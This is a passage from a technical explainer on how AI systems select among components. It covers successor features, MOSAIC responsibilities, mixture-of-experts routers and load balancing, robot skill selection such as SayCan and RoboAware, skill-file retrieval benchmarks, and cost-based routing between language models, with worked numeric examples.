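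The guarantee sets only a minimum, so the result can still fall short of the best possible. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that one policy is worth 5 from the robot's current position, and that several steps along its route the robot reaches a place where a second policy is worth 8. If the second policy is worth little before that place, the robot starts with the first, switches on the way and collects 8. Now suppose engineers add a third policy that takes a different route and is worth 6 from the start. The robot follows it and collects 6, because the first policy's value of 5 doesn't include the benefit of switching later. The guarantee still holds, since no single policy was worth more than 6 at the start, but the larger library produced a worse result. Barreto and colleagues say the result is at least as good as one based on any subset of the policies, which is a stronger claim than their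 theorem supports.

Calculating the value of every stored policy on a new task could take as long as learning the task. Successor features avoid this when the new task differs only in its reward. The designer describes each step by a list of features, such as whether the robot delivered a parcel or bumped into furniture, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For each policy, the agent learns the total of each feature to expect in future, with later steps discounted, and these totals are the successor features. The policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals, so the agent can recalculate it for new weights without relearning the totals.

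The table gives two policies for the delivery robot, starting from the same state. Each delivered parcel is worth 1.

| Policy | Expected parcels | Expected bumps | Value if a bump costs 0.2 | Value if a bump costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Careful | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the penalty for a bump rises, the careful policy becomes the better choice, and the robot can determine this without retraining either policy. If nobody gives the robot the new weights, it can estimate them from the rewards it receives. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses a similar separation to let users adjust an agent's behaviour. The agent learns separate values for different behaviours, and the user hides some of these values when the agent makes decisions.

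Successor features don't help when the environment changes. A sliding door changes what happens when the robot pushes, so the stored totals are wrong wherever the robot has to pass through that door. The chosen features should also be able to express the new reward, although *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the performance guarantees to some rewards that they can't express.

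Estimation errors weaken the guarantee too. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, the new policy can fall short of the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overestimate one choice by ε and underestimate a better one by ε. It can make this mistake at every step, so the loss is multiplied by the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The maximum loss is 20ε when γ is 0.9 and 200ε when γ is 0.99. This is a worst case, but choosing the highest estimate does favour overestimates, so a single stored policy with badly inflated values can take control in states where it performs poorly.

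Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of 250 navigation tasks in which an agent had to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal. The rewards for three types of object changed from task to task. The method's average return was more than double that of an earlier technique for reusing policies, which had itself roughly doubled the return of ordinary Q-learning. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets. As it learned, it got better at reaching eight others that it had never trained on. This shows that stored policies can be useful for new goals, but the researchers helped the arm considerably by using the distances to all twelve targets as features, so the agent already had what it needed to express the eight new rewards.

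### Selecting by prediction error

In 1998, Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato proposed another way of choosing, as a model of how the brain controls movement. In their design, later known as MOSAIC, each module pairs a controller with a forward model, which predicts the result of a command. Someone lifting a carton, for example, might have one module for full cartons and another for empty ones. If the carton rises faster than the full-carton module predicted, control shifts towards the empty-carton module.

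MOSAIC turns the prediction errors into shares of control called responsibilities. If module *i* has error *eᵢ*, its responsibility is

λᵢ = exp(−*eᵢ*²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−*eⱼ*²/2σ²)

where σ² is the variance that the designer expects in the errors and the sum runs over all modules. With a variance of 1, an error of 1 gives exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and an error of 2 gives exp(−2) = 0.135. Dividing each by their total gives responsibilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. The system blends the controllers' commands in these proportions, and the module with the greater responsibility also learns more from the experience, so different modules come to specialise in different conditions.

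A larger σ makes the selection softer. With the same two errors, σ = 2 gives responsibilities of 0.59 and 0.41, while σ = 0.5 gives 0.998 and 0.002, which is almost hard selection. The modules' errors can be compared because all the modules predict the same quantity in the same units, whereas separately written rewards may not be comparable.

The system can calculate a prediction error only after it has acted and observed the result. Wolpert and Kawato therefore added a part that predicts responsibilities before the movement from cues such as how full the carton looks. If the cue is misleading, prediction errors correct the choice once the movement begins.

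A delivery robot with modules for both kinds of door could use this method to tell which kind it faces. When it pushes on a sliding door, the hinged-door model predicts that the door will swing open, and the sliding-door model predicts that it will stay shut. The sliding-door model is right, so control passes to its module. The robot doesn't have to fail many times to learn that pushing has a low value here, but it must already have learned a model of sliding doors.

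However, a module that predicts accurately may still control the robot badly. Its forward model may correctly predict that the robot is about to hit a wall, which gives its controller more responsibility but doesn't make it turn. Prediction errors also don't reveal a change in reward. If the building's owner decides that bumps should carry a larger penalty, the doors and furniture behave as before, so the responsibilities stay the same. Successor features, by contrast, can handle a new reward but not a new kind of door. Some reinforcement-learning versions of MOSAIC pass a reward signal between modules, so that a module gets credit for handing control to one that can finish the task.

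The responsibilities also add up to 1 even when no module fits the situation. With a variance of 1, errors of 5 and 6 give the first module a responsibility of 0.996, although its prediction is very poor. If the robot has no sliding-door module, the least inaccurate of its modules takes over. To detect that a skill is missing, the designer has to check how large the errors are as well as which is smallest.

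## How does a neural network learn to route work among its own experts?

MOSAIC divides control among its modules using a rule similar to one that Jacobs and colleagues published seven years earlier, in 1991, for training a mixture of experts. Both rules give the most weight to the module with the smallest error. In the 1991 design, however, the router has to choose an expert from the input alone, before there is any error to measure. The correct answer is available only during training, when it shows which expert the router should have favoured.

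### Making experts compete

Earlier mixtures combined the experts' outputs and measured the error of the combined output. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this makes the experts cooperate. Each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes the error all the others must correct, and many experts end up contributing to the output for every input.

Suppose the correct output is 10, expert A outputs 8, expert B outputs 14, and the router gives each a weight of one half. The blend is 11, which is too high, so training lowers both outputs. This improves the blend but moves A, which was already too low, further from the correct answer.

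The remedy is to treat the router's weights as probabilities of picking each expert, and to make each expert produce the whole answer. The simplest error of this kind is the average of the experts' squared errors, weighted by those probabilities. Training then raises A and lowers B, as it should. But B is off by 4 and A by only 2, so B gets twice as large a correction, and the worse expert learns faster. Jacobs and colleagues got better results with a different error:

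E = −log Σᵢ *pᵢ* exp(−½(*d* − *oᵢ*)²)

Here *d* is the correct output, *oᵢ* is the output of expert *i*, and *pᵢ* is the probability the router assigns to that expert. Apart from a constant, the sum is the likelihood of the correct output if the system picks one expert at random with these probabilities and adds noise to its output. Each expert's correction is now its distance from the correct output multiplied by its share of that sum.

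In the example, A contributes exp(−2) = 0.135 to the sum and B contributes exp(−8) = 0.0003, each multiplied by one half. A's share is 99.75%, so its correction is about 200 times as large as B's. Training also moves the router's probabilities towards these shares. When a similar input arrives, A gives a better answer and has a higher probability, so its share is larger still. B hardly changes, so it can still learn inputs that A handles badly.

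In the vowel experiment, the router began by giving every expert the same probability, and all the experts moved towards the same compromise. Then some experts began to get slightly more of their error from one pair of similar vowels than from the other. Training amplified these differences until different experts handled the two pairs. In every run, whether there were four or eight experts, only two or three stayed in use.

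A harder experiment showed that mixtures generalise better than single networks, which that one had not. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) tested the systems on ten vowels, spoken by people whose speech was not in the training data. With only two sound frequencies as input, the mixtures misclassified 15.1% of the vowels, compared with 23.3% for single networks. The mixtures started with more parameters, but the researchers had already tried larger single networks and found little benefit.

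Nowlan and Hinton also trained a mixture whose router received each speaker's identity while the experts received only the frequencies. In a typical result, one expert handled 84% of the men and a second handled 87% of the children, although nobody had programmed the system to group speakers this way. The women were divided among several experts. Many experts again went almost unused, which Nowlan and Hinton thought helped the mixtures generalise by removing surplus parameters. In a large language model, however, unused experts waste memory and training.

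### Inside a sparse layer

The 1991 method runs every expert on every training example, which would take a lot of computation in a large model. Current language models use sparse layers, which run only a few experts for each token. These layers replace the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a standard language model that process each token separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

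A typical sparse layer works as follows:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers. The router compares this list with a learned list for each expert and gives each expert a score.
2. The router keeps the *k* highest scores.
3. A function called softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.
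4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs using the weights.
5. In some models, one or more shared experts also process every token, and the layer adds their output to the result. The other experts then don't each have to learn what all tokens need.

The table shows four experts, with *k* = 2. A real expert outputs thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the arithmetic.

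| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Softmax over all four | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Weight after keeping the top two | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 3 | −1 | not computed | not computed |

The weighted sum is 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × (−1) = 1.92. If a shared expert outputs 0.5, the layer's result is 2.42.

Models differ in how they calculate the weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses a sigmoid function to convert each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, then divides each chosen expert's number by the sum for all the chosen experts (*Affinity Is Not Enough*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4 uses a different function but follows the same general procedure.

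The router can learn from the prediction error because the weights 0.73 and 0.27 change smoothly with the scores of experts 1 and 2. If a higher result would have reduced the error, training raises expert 1's score relative to expert 2's. Experts 3 and 4 produced no output, so this token doesn't show whether they would have done better, and it doesn't train them. In the 1991 method, by contrast, every expert produces an answer that training can compare with the others.

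### Why early luck leads to collapse

The experts are all untrained at first, so the router has no good basis for choosing among them. Each expert therefore receives an arbitrary mix of inputs, which makes it hard to specialise. If one expert happens to do slightly better, the router sends it more inputs, so it gets more training and its lead grows.

*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with data points scattered around two different lines. The system has three modules, each of which can learn one line, so the best solution gives each line its own module. But if one module starts out closer to the data than the others, the router sends all the data to that module, which settles on a compromise that fits neither line well. The router correctly estimates that this module is currently the best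 of the three, but it would have to spend a long time training a worse one to find the better solution.

They then compared methods of training a router that picks one module at a time. The tests were image classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Value-based methods, like the Q-learning of the previous section, estimated how good each module was, while policy-gradient methods directly adjusted the probability of choosing each module. Two other methods used a smooth approximation of the all-or-nothing choice.

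When the router received each example's task label, the value-based methods did best on both problems. On images, their lead grew with the number of routed layers. Rosenbaum and colleagues think the reason is exploration. If two modules seem almost equally good, a policy-gradient router keeps alternating between them, so each module trains on examples that would suit the other. When they modified a policy-gradient method to pick its top-ranked module more often, it behaved more like a value-based one.

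Without task labels, a single router for all the layers did no better than guessing. On the language task it did worse, scoring 0% where guessing would score 33%, because it chose a fourth answer that existed only for technical reasons. When each layer had its own router, Q-learning and a close variant learned something without collapsing, but their accuracy stayed about 30% below that of the systems with labels.

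In another design, which sorted the images into groups before routing them, nearly every method collapsed, yet accuracy was as good as an ordinary network's. A fully collapsed router always uses the same modules, so the system is in effect an ordinary network. Engineers who check only accuracy could therefore miss a collapse.

These networks were small, and the researchers did little tuning. Their routers also picked a single module, whereas a sparse layer usually combines several. The researchers got the best results from plain gradient descent and found that more elaborate training algorithms could fail, but developers of sparse language models use such algorithms successfully. The study is therefore better evidence about what causes collapse than about how often it would happen in a current language model.

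### The balancing loss

The standard way to prevent collapse is to add a penalty for uneven use to the error that training minimises. For *n* experts, the penalty is

L = *n* Σᵢ *fᵢPᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability that the router gives expert *i*, including on tokens that go elsewhere. With four experts and one expert per token, it works out like this:

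| Use of the experts | Token shares | Mean probabilities | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1 |
| Uneven | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.84 |
| One expert takes everything | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

The token shares come from counting all-or-nothing choices, so training can adjust the router only through the probabilities. The penalty pushes each expert's probability down in proportion to its current share of tokens. In the uneven case, the push on the first expert is seven times as strong as on each of the others. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, lowering the busiest expert's probability raises those of the rest. This can bring experts that the router never chooses back into use, which the prediction error alone can't do.

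Using the experts evenly also makes training faster. Developers spread the experts over many chips, and when one expert is overloaded, the other chips have to wait for it. The experts don't all have to be equally busy to avoid this delay. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a busy expert and a quiet one on the same chip can offset each other, and DeepSeek-V2 also balanced the load between chips.

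Developers multiply the penalty by a weight before adding it to the prediction error. If the weight is too small, the penalty has little effect, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes. If it is too large, the experts stay equally busy but the model becomes less accurate. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes this loss of accuracy to a conflict between balancing the experts' workloads and letting them specialise.

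### How balancing interferes with specialisation

How much load balancing conflicts with specialisation depends on which tokens the developer balances over. If the penalty for uneven load applies within a single Thai article, the router has to spread Thai text over all the experts, and no expert can specialise in Thai. If it applies to a large batch of text in many languages, a few experts can take all the Thai while others take the Korean, and every expert can still process an equal share of the tokens.

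In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) measured this with Wikipedia articles in eight languages that use different scripts. Their model had 32 experts and sent each token to four of them. Each language made up an eighth of the text, so a separate group of four experts could handle each language with a perfectly even load. They measured specialisation as the share of an expert's tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over all experts and excluding tokens, such as digits, that appear in every language.

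Researchers trained models with 98 combinations of balancing method, balancing strength and number of text sequences to balance over. When they balanced within one sequence, weakening the balancing penalty increased specialisation but left some experts underused, an almost direct trade-off. Balancing over more sequences, up to the whole batch of 64, improved both specialisation and even use of the experts. Models that combined the two better also predicted text better. Balancing over more sequences also helped in a model 35 times larger.

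Developers can get narrow balancing by accident. Falke and colleagues note that many public training programs balance over the tokens on one device by default, and in large training runs those tokens may all come from a single sequence. Balancing over the whole batch requires extra communication for the devices to exchange their counts. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose it anyway. The EMO model from the first section goes further by restricting each document to a limited pool of experts.

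### Balancing without a large penalty

DeepSeek-V3 balances the load among its experts mainly by adding a number called a bias to each expert's score. After each batch, the training program lowers the biases of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones by a small fixed amount. The router uses the biased scores only to choose experts, and the weights for blending their outputs still come from the original scores.

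In the four-expert example, suppose expert 2 has been overloaded for many batches and its bias has reached −0.3, while expert 3's has reached +0.3. The router adds these biases when choosing experts, which changes their scores from 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.8, so it now picks experts 1 and 3. It then blends their outputs using the original scores of 2.0 and 0.5, which gives weights of 0.82 and 0.18. Expert 3 gets some training this way, without the bias exaggerating how well it suits the token.

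DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 both use this method but keep a weak penalty within each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance there. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes several early layers where the router doesn't learn. A fixed rule, like those in the robots, assigns each token to experts by its number in the model's vocabulary, so the same word fragment always goes to the same experts, regardless of context or early luck.

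Studies disagree about how much better the bias method is. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measures how well the subject of a text predicts which expert the router will choose. Raising the weight of the penalty from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.4 made the load more even but weakened this link. Even at 0.4, the load was less even and the link weaker than with either of two bias methods. Falke and colleagues, however, found that the choice of method mattered little when they balanced over enough text. They add that DeepSeek first reported an advantage for the bias method, but later work found the two about equal when both balanced over the same amount of text. Some of the bias method's apparent advantage may therefore come from balancing over more text.

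### How far learned routing falls short

An even load across experts doesn't show that a router has learned to divide the work well, because choosing experts at random would also spread the work evenly, without any specialisation. To test whether the router has learned this, researchers need a task for which they already know a good division.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, created such tasks from known rules. In the simplest, each example contains two numbers and a label saying which rule applies, and each rule multiplies the numbers by its own constants and adds the results. One rule might be 2*x* − *y* and another *x* + 3*y*. They compared four systems of about the same size, giving each modular system as many modules as there were rules:

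- a monolithic network that receives the numbers and the label
- a modular system that learns to weight its modules' outputs using the numbers and the label
- a modular system that learns these weights from the label alone
- a perfectly routed system, in which the researchers assign one module to each rule.

They trained about 20,000 models on sets of 2 to 32 rules. The perfectly routed system won most of the comparisons and learned faster. The ordinary learned modular system usually beat the monolithic network, but often only by a small margin. With only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. As the number of rules grew, perfect routing became more valuable, but the learned systems collapsed more and specialised less, so they fell further short of it.

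The system that routed by label alone had all the information it needed and nothing else. It did better than the ordinary modular system, but it still underused some modules and assigned several rules to others, so missing information can't fully explain the poor routing. The system also has to learn what each module does while learning when to use it, the same circular problem that Rosenbaum and colleagues described. The modular design isn't at fault, because the perfectly routed system had the same modules.

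Mittal and colleagues tested only soft selection, did not tune the training settings for each system, and did not use a balancing loss, though they suggested one as a possible remedy. Their results therefore do not show whether a balanced sparse layer would do better.

Falke and colleagues tested this on natural text. They built a reference router that sends tokens typical of one language to the four experts reserved for that language, and leaves other tokens, such as punctuation and many names, to a learned router. Wider balancing improved the learned routers, but the model with the reference router still predicted text better than the models with any of the learned routers they tried.

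The reference router is only the best of those tested, and it depends on which tokens the researchers assigned by language. It worked best when they assigned about half of the tokens this way. When they assigned every token by language, the model did worse than with learned routing, so an obvious human category can be a poor guide to dividing work among the experts. The main experiments also used a model with a single sparse layer and text with unusually clear divisions. The usual training data for language models has no such agreed divisions, so researchers can't build a similar reference router to measure how far a full-sized model falls short.

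## How do language models choose among skills, tools and other models?

A router inside a network learns which expert suits which input while the experts are training. A language model can choose among skills without this training. If engineers describe each skill in a sentence, the model can compare the descriptions with a request, even for skills added after its training ended. But a description covers only what a skill is for, not whether it will work in the present situation.

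### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Google researchers built SayCan for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) point out that a language model may respond to a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the robot doesn't have one. They therefore restricted the model to a list of the robot's skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge".

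SayCan estimates how useful each skill is by calculating how likely the language model is to produce the skill's description as the next step of its answer. A second network estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge yet. The numbers here are only an illustration.

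| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge, but the product is higher for finding one first. Once a sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, making the product 0.48 even if the usefulness stays at 0.6. After each skill, SayCan adds the skill's description to the text and scores the whole list again, until the best choice is "done".

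The product equals the probability that a skill makes progress if a failed skill never helps and the first number is the probability that a successful one does. The first number only approximates this because it is the probability of the text describing the skill, which awkward wording can lower. The second number is a learned value, as in reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no discounting, a skill's value is its probability of success. In SayCan the value only approximated this probability, because the robot mostly ran policies learned from demonstrations, while the values came from separate policies learned by trial and error.

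Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen. SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74%. Without the estimates of success, it chose correctly for only 67%. The gap was widest on the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can, where it chose correctly for 64% with the estimates and 18% without them. In the real kitchen, the full system planned 81% correctly and carried out 60%. The researchers attributed 65% of the errors to the language model, which often stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects.

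To add skills for opening and closing drawers, the researchers gave SayCan the skills' descriptions and value functions, along with an example. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly and did no worse on other instructions, but the robot completed only a third of the drawer requests because the new movements were unreliable. Teaching SayCan to choose the new skills was therefore much easier than getting the robot to perform them.

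Ahn and colleagues trained shared networks for the many skills on SayCan's list, rather than a separate network for each one. The networks take a skill's description as an input and behave accordingly. The results are therefore evidence for selecting skills at run time, but not for training them separately.

### What newer robot systems do

SayCan consults a large language model before every skill. *Conditionally Combining Robot Skills using Large Language Models* (Zentner, Julian and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that consults one a single time per task, to write a list that pairs conditions with skills. One entry might be "if the gripper is open and around the drawer handle, close the gripper". A far smaller network then checks the conditions as the robot moves and blends the skills whose conditions are true. The list resembles the fixed rules that engineers write for robots, and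 a person can edit it before the robot starts.

The quality of the list depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. They tried nine formats on 50 simulated tasks, using the model PaLM 2 and a set of ready-made skills. The robot could barely perform 3 tasks with the worst format, but reliably performed 15 with the best.

Many recent systems use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs one with a second model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which reasons about space, objects and causes and guides the robot through longer tasks. The reasoning model can give any instruction instead of scoring a fixed list of skills, but the vision-language-action model may not be able to carry it out.

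*RoboAware* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses that uncertainty by adding a small learned model to a coding agent, a language model that controls the robot by writing short programs. The agent can build a movement from separate parts that find an object, plan a grasp and plan the arm's path. It can also hand over to an end-to-end network, which is better at delicate contact but less reliable in unfamiliar scenes. RoboAware divides each skill into five stages, such as perceiving the object and performing the grasp, and the small model chooses between the two methods at every stage that allows both.

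The small model learns from comparisons that a real robot could not make. During training, the simulator saves the exact state of the scene, runs one method, restores the scene and runs the other. The model learns a value for each method from both results, using a form of Q-learning. Without the restored scene, it would learn only from the result of the method it had chosen.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in three sets of simulated tests.

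| How the system chooses | LIBERO-Pro | RoboSuite | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always separate parts | 54.8 | 67.5 | 41.9 |
| Always end-to-end networks | 49.5 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| The coding agent decides | 51.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Learned model, once per task | 59.3 | 70.0 | 51.9 |
| Learned model, at each stage | 73.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

When the coding agent chose the method itself, the robot did slightly worse than when it always used separate parts. A capable language model can write a working program for either method and still be poor at predicting which will succeed. SayCan's second number, an estimate of how likely a skill is to succeed, was meant to solve the same problem.

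These are the developers' own results, and all come from simulators. The 1,000 test runs used different scene arrangements from training, but apparently the same 100 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also switched off the memory that some competing systems use to learn from earlier attempts. On RoboTwin, one end-to-end network alone completed 85.6% of tasks, so RoboAware's lead over the best single network was small.

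### Skills stored as code or text

Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stored its skills as programs. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) reports that Voyager's skill library kept growing and that the agent found old skills by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Such an agent gains abilities without changing its language model's weights.

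Many current agents store skills as files of written instructions, a format that Anthropic introduced in 2025 and that other companies' agents now use too. These files differ from tools, which are programs such as calculators or search engines that a model can call. A skill file explains how to do a whole job and may tell the model which tools to use. For example, a software team might write one about changing the structure of its customer database. An agent would use it in four steps:

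1. Description. The file has a name and a line about when it applies, such as "use when adding or removing columns in the customer database".
2. Retrieval. The agent compares the user's request with the names and descriptions. In a large library, a search program first shortens the list.
3. Loading. If a description seems to match, the agent opens the file, which adds the full procedure to the text that the language model is processing.
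4. Execution. The model follows the procedure: back up the data, try the change on a copy, and never delete a column that another program still uses.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so loading files only when needed leaves more room for the task. However, the agent has to decide whether a file is relevant before reading the procedure in it.

The search in step 2 can combine several signals. *AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes skill files from a user's repeated requests, first rewrites the latest request so that it makes sense on its own. It then gives each skill a score of λ*d* + (1 − λ)*b*, where *d* measures similarity of meaning, *b* measures shared words, and λ sets the balance between them. If *d* is 0.8, *b* is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The system loads the highest-scoring skills above a threshold, or none if no skill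 reaches it. The threshold therefore lets the arbiter decline every skill, which SayCan can do only by ending the task. AutoSkill also instructs the model to ignore any loaded skill that doesn't fit.

Choosing a skill by similarity can fail because a skill may be on the right topic but need conditions that don't hold. The system in *Learning by Doing* (2026) therefore removes retired versions, skills with unresolved conflicts and skills for other tools or settings before it ranks the rest. It also keeps a separate record of whether the agent used a skill, since an agent may open a skill's file without following it.

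In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the later steps separately. They collected 79 real skill files and wrote 177 tasks, which they scored on requirements that a strong model wouldn't meet without the file. They ran eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. A harness is the program around a language model that manages its tools and the text it receives.

| Model and harness | Opened the right file | Requirements met after opening it |
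|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 97% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 97% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 32% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 65% | 57% |

In Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed skill files almost as well as GPT-5.5 but usually failed to open them. The same model opened the right file twice as often in another harness, Codex. When Han and colleagues put the whole file into the initial instructions, models used the skills more often but followed them no better. Choosing a skill and carrying it out are therefore separate problems, even when one model does both.

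Only partly following a skill file can be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs with skills to runs of the same model on the same task without them. They scored each run, giving 70% of the weight to completing the required steps and 30% to avoiding forbidden ones. Skills improved the results when this score was above about 0.5 and made them worse when it was lower. A model that abandons a prescribed method partway may produce something that fits neither the file nor its own usual approach. Some of this pattern may have another cause, since a run that goes wrong for unrelated reasons is likely to have both a low score and poor results.

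### How selection changes as the library grows

Li measured selection alone, using invented skills to make library size easy to control. The pool had 200 skills in eight areas, such as mathematics, coding and translation. The model was given a task and a single list of every skill description, and had to name the matching skill. Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, with libraries of 5 to 200 skills.

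Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 and reached about 20% at 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy = α / (1 + (*N*/κ)^γ)

Here *N* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy halves, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α was about 0.97, κ was 91.8 and γ was 1.72. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of about 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200. The decline in these figures is gradual, although Li calls it a phase transition, which suggests a sudden drop at a critical size.

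Similar descriptions reduced accuracy more than the number of skills alone. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. Li then paired each skill with a similar competitor, such as one that adds numbers and one that averages them. In a library of 20 skills made up of such pairs, accuracy was 18% to 30% lower. The length of the skills' instructions made no clear difference.

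Li also tried having the model choose in two stages, first a group of similar skills and then one skill within it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. However, the groups in this test contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one of them counted as correct, so some of the recorded errors would have been harmless in practice.

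Later tests used real skill files and newer models. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) hid the right skills among up to 50,000 others and let the models list, search and read the files before choosing. Its score, from 0 to 1, falls when a model misses a skill it needs or picks one it doesn't. The table shows how many irrelevant skills were present when the score dropped by at least 0.1 and stayed at least that low, and how many were present when the model found none of the right skills in 80% of cases.

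| Model | Score down by 0.1 | No right skill in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 27 | about 6,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 46 | about 35,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 56 | not reached at 50,000 |
| Opus 4.7 | about 195 | not reached at 50,000 |

Newer models don't fail with a library of 100 skills as GPT-4o did, though being able to search and read files also helped them. They were still unreliable in the largest library, where GPT-5.5 found none of the right skills in 60% of cases and Opus 4.7 found none in 40%. The exact thresholds are uncertain because all the failure rates reported for the largest libraries are multiples of 10%, so each may rest on as few as ten cases.

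With 50 extra skills, GPT-5.5 also scored lower when they closely resembled the right ones (0.59) than when they were unrelated to the task (0.84). Real libraries tend to accumulate such near-duplicates, for example when several departments each write their own file for monthly reports.

Han and colleagues tested smaller libraries of 1 to 30 skills. Performance dropped as libraries grew from 1 to 10 skills and then changed little. Models rarely opened the wrong file, and most failures came from not opening any. Li's test couldn't show this kind of failure because the model had to name a skill every time.

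The two later studies disagree about the opposite error, using a skill when none applies. Han and colleagues gave six models 53 tasks on the same topic as a skill but outside its purpose. The models that used skills best on suitable tasks also tended to use them most often on these. Zhu and colleagues found that most models correctly declined to use a skill when related ones were present but none applied. The results may differ because many of Han's tasks required documents on a skill's topic, which makes the skill look relevant.

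When a skill library is very large, a search program does much of the choosing. *SkillRet* (2026) tested search methods on 16,129 public skills and concluded that finding the right skill is far from a solved problem. *SkillBrowser* (2026) describes a test with 26,262 candidates and a search system that can decline to load anything. A survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), cites work on collections of about 80,000 skills, where names and descriptions were not enough and search had to use the full text of the files, then rank the results a second time. This is more complicated than choosing from one-line descriptions, but the agent still loads only the files it selects.

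### Routing among whole models

The components can also be complete language models. A cheap, fast model can handle many requests as well as an expensive one, so a router that recognises those requests saves money. Businesses have used routing mainly to cut costs, according to Mills (2026) in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to pay more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, a service that offers access to about 400 models.

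One method uses a router that predicts how difficult a request is before any model answers it. Suppose a call to a small model costs 1 and a call to a large one costs 5. For a certain kind of request, the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. If a correct answer is worth *V*, the small model's expected benefit is 0.6*V* − 1 and the large one's is 0.9*V* − 5, so the large model is better when *V* is more than about 13. The router therefore needs good estimates of both success rates, and someone has to decide what a correct answer is worth.

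Another method is to try the small model first and use the large one only if the small one fails. With the same numbers, the average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, compared with 5 for always using the large model. If the small model gets three attempts but its retries never help, the average rises to 3.8. On harder requests, where the small model succeeds only 20% of the time, the same three attempts raise the average to 6.6, which is more than always using the large model.

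Handing a task to a stronger model also depends on noticing that the weaker one has failed. A coding agent can run tests on its program, but a wrong answer to a factual question may look as convincing as a right one. Business Standard describes NeMo Switchyard, an NVIDIA router that uses test results, error messages and other signals from the work in progress to choose between models. For example, a strong model might study a software bug, a smaller one write the repair, and the strong one return only if the tests fail. NVIDIA reports that in its internal tests, Switchyard kept the accuracy of a leading model at about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

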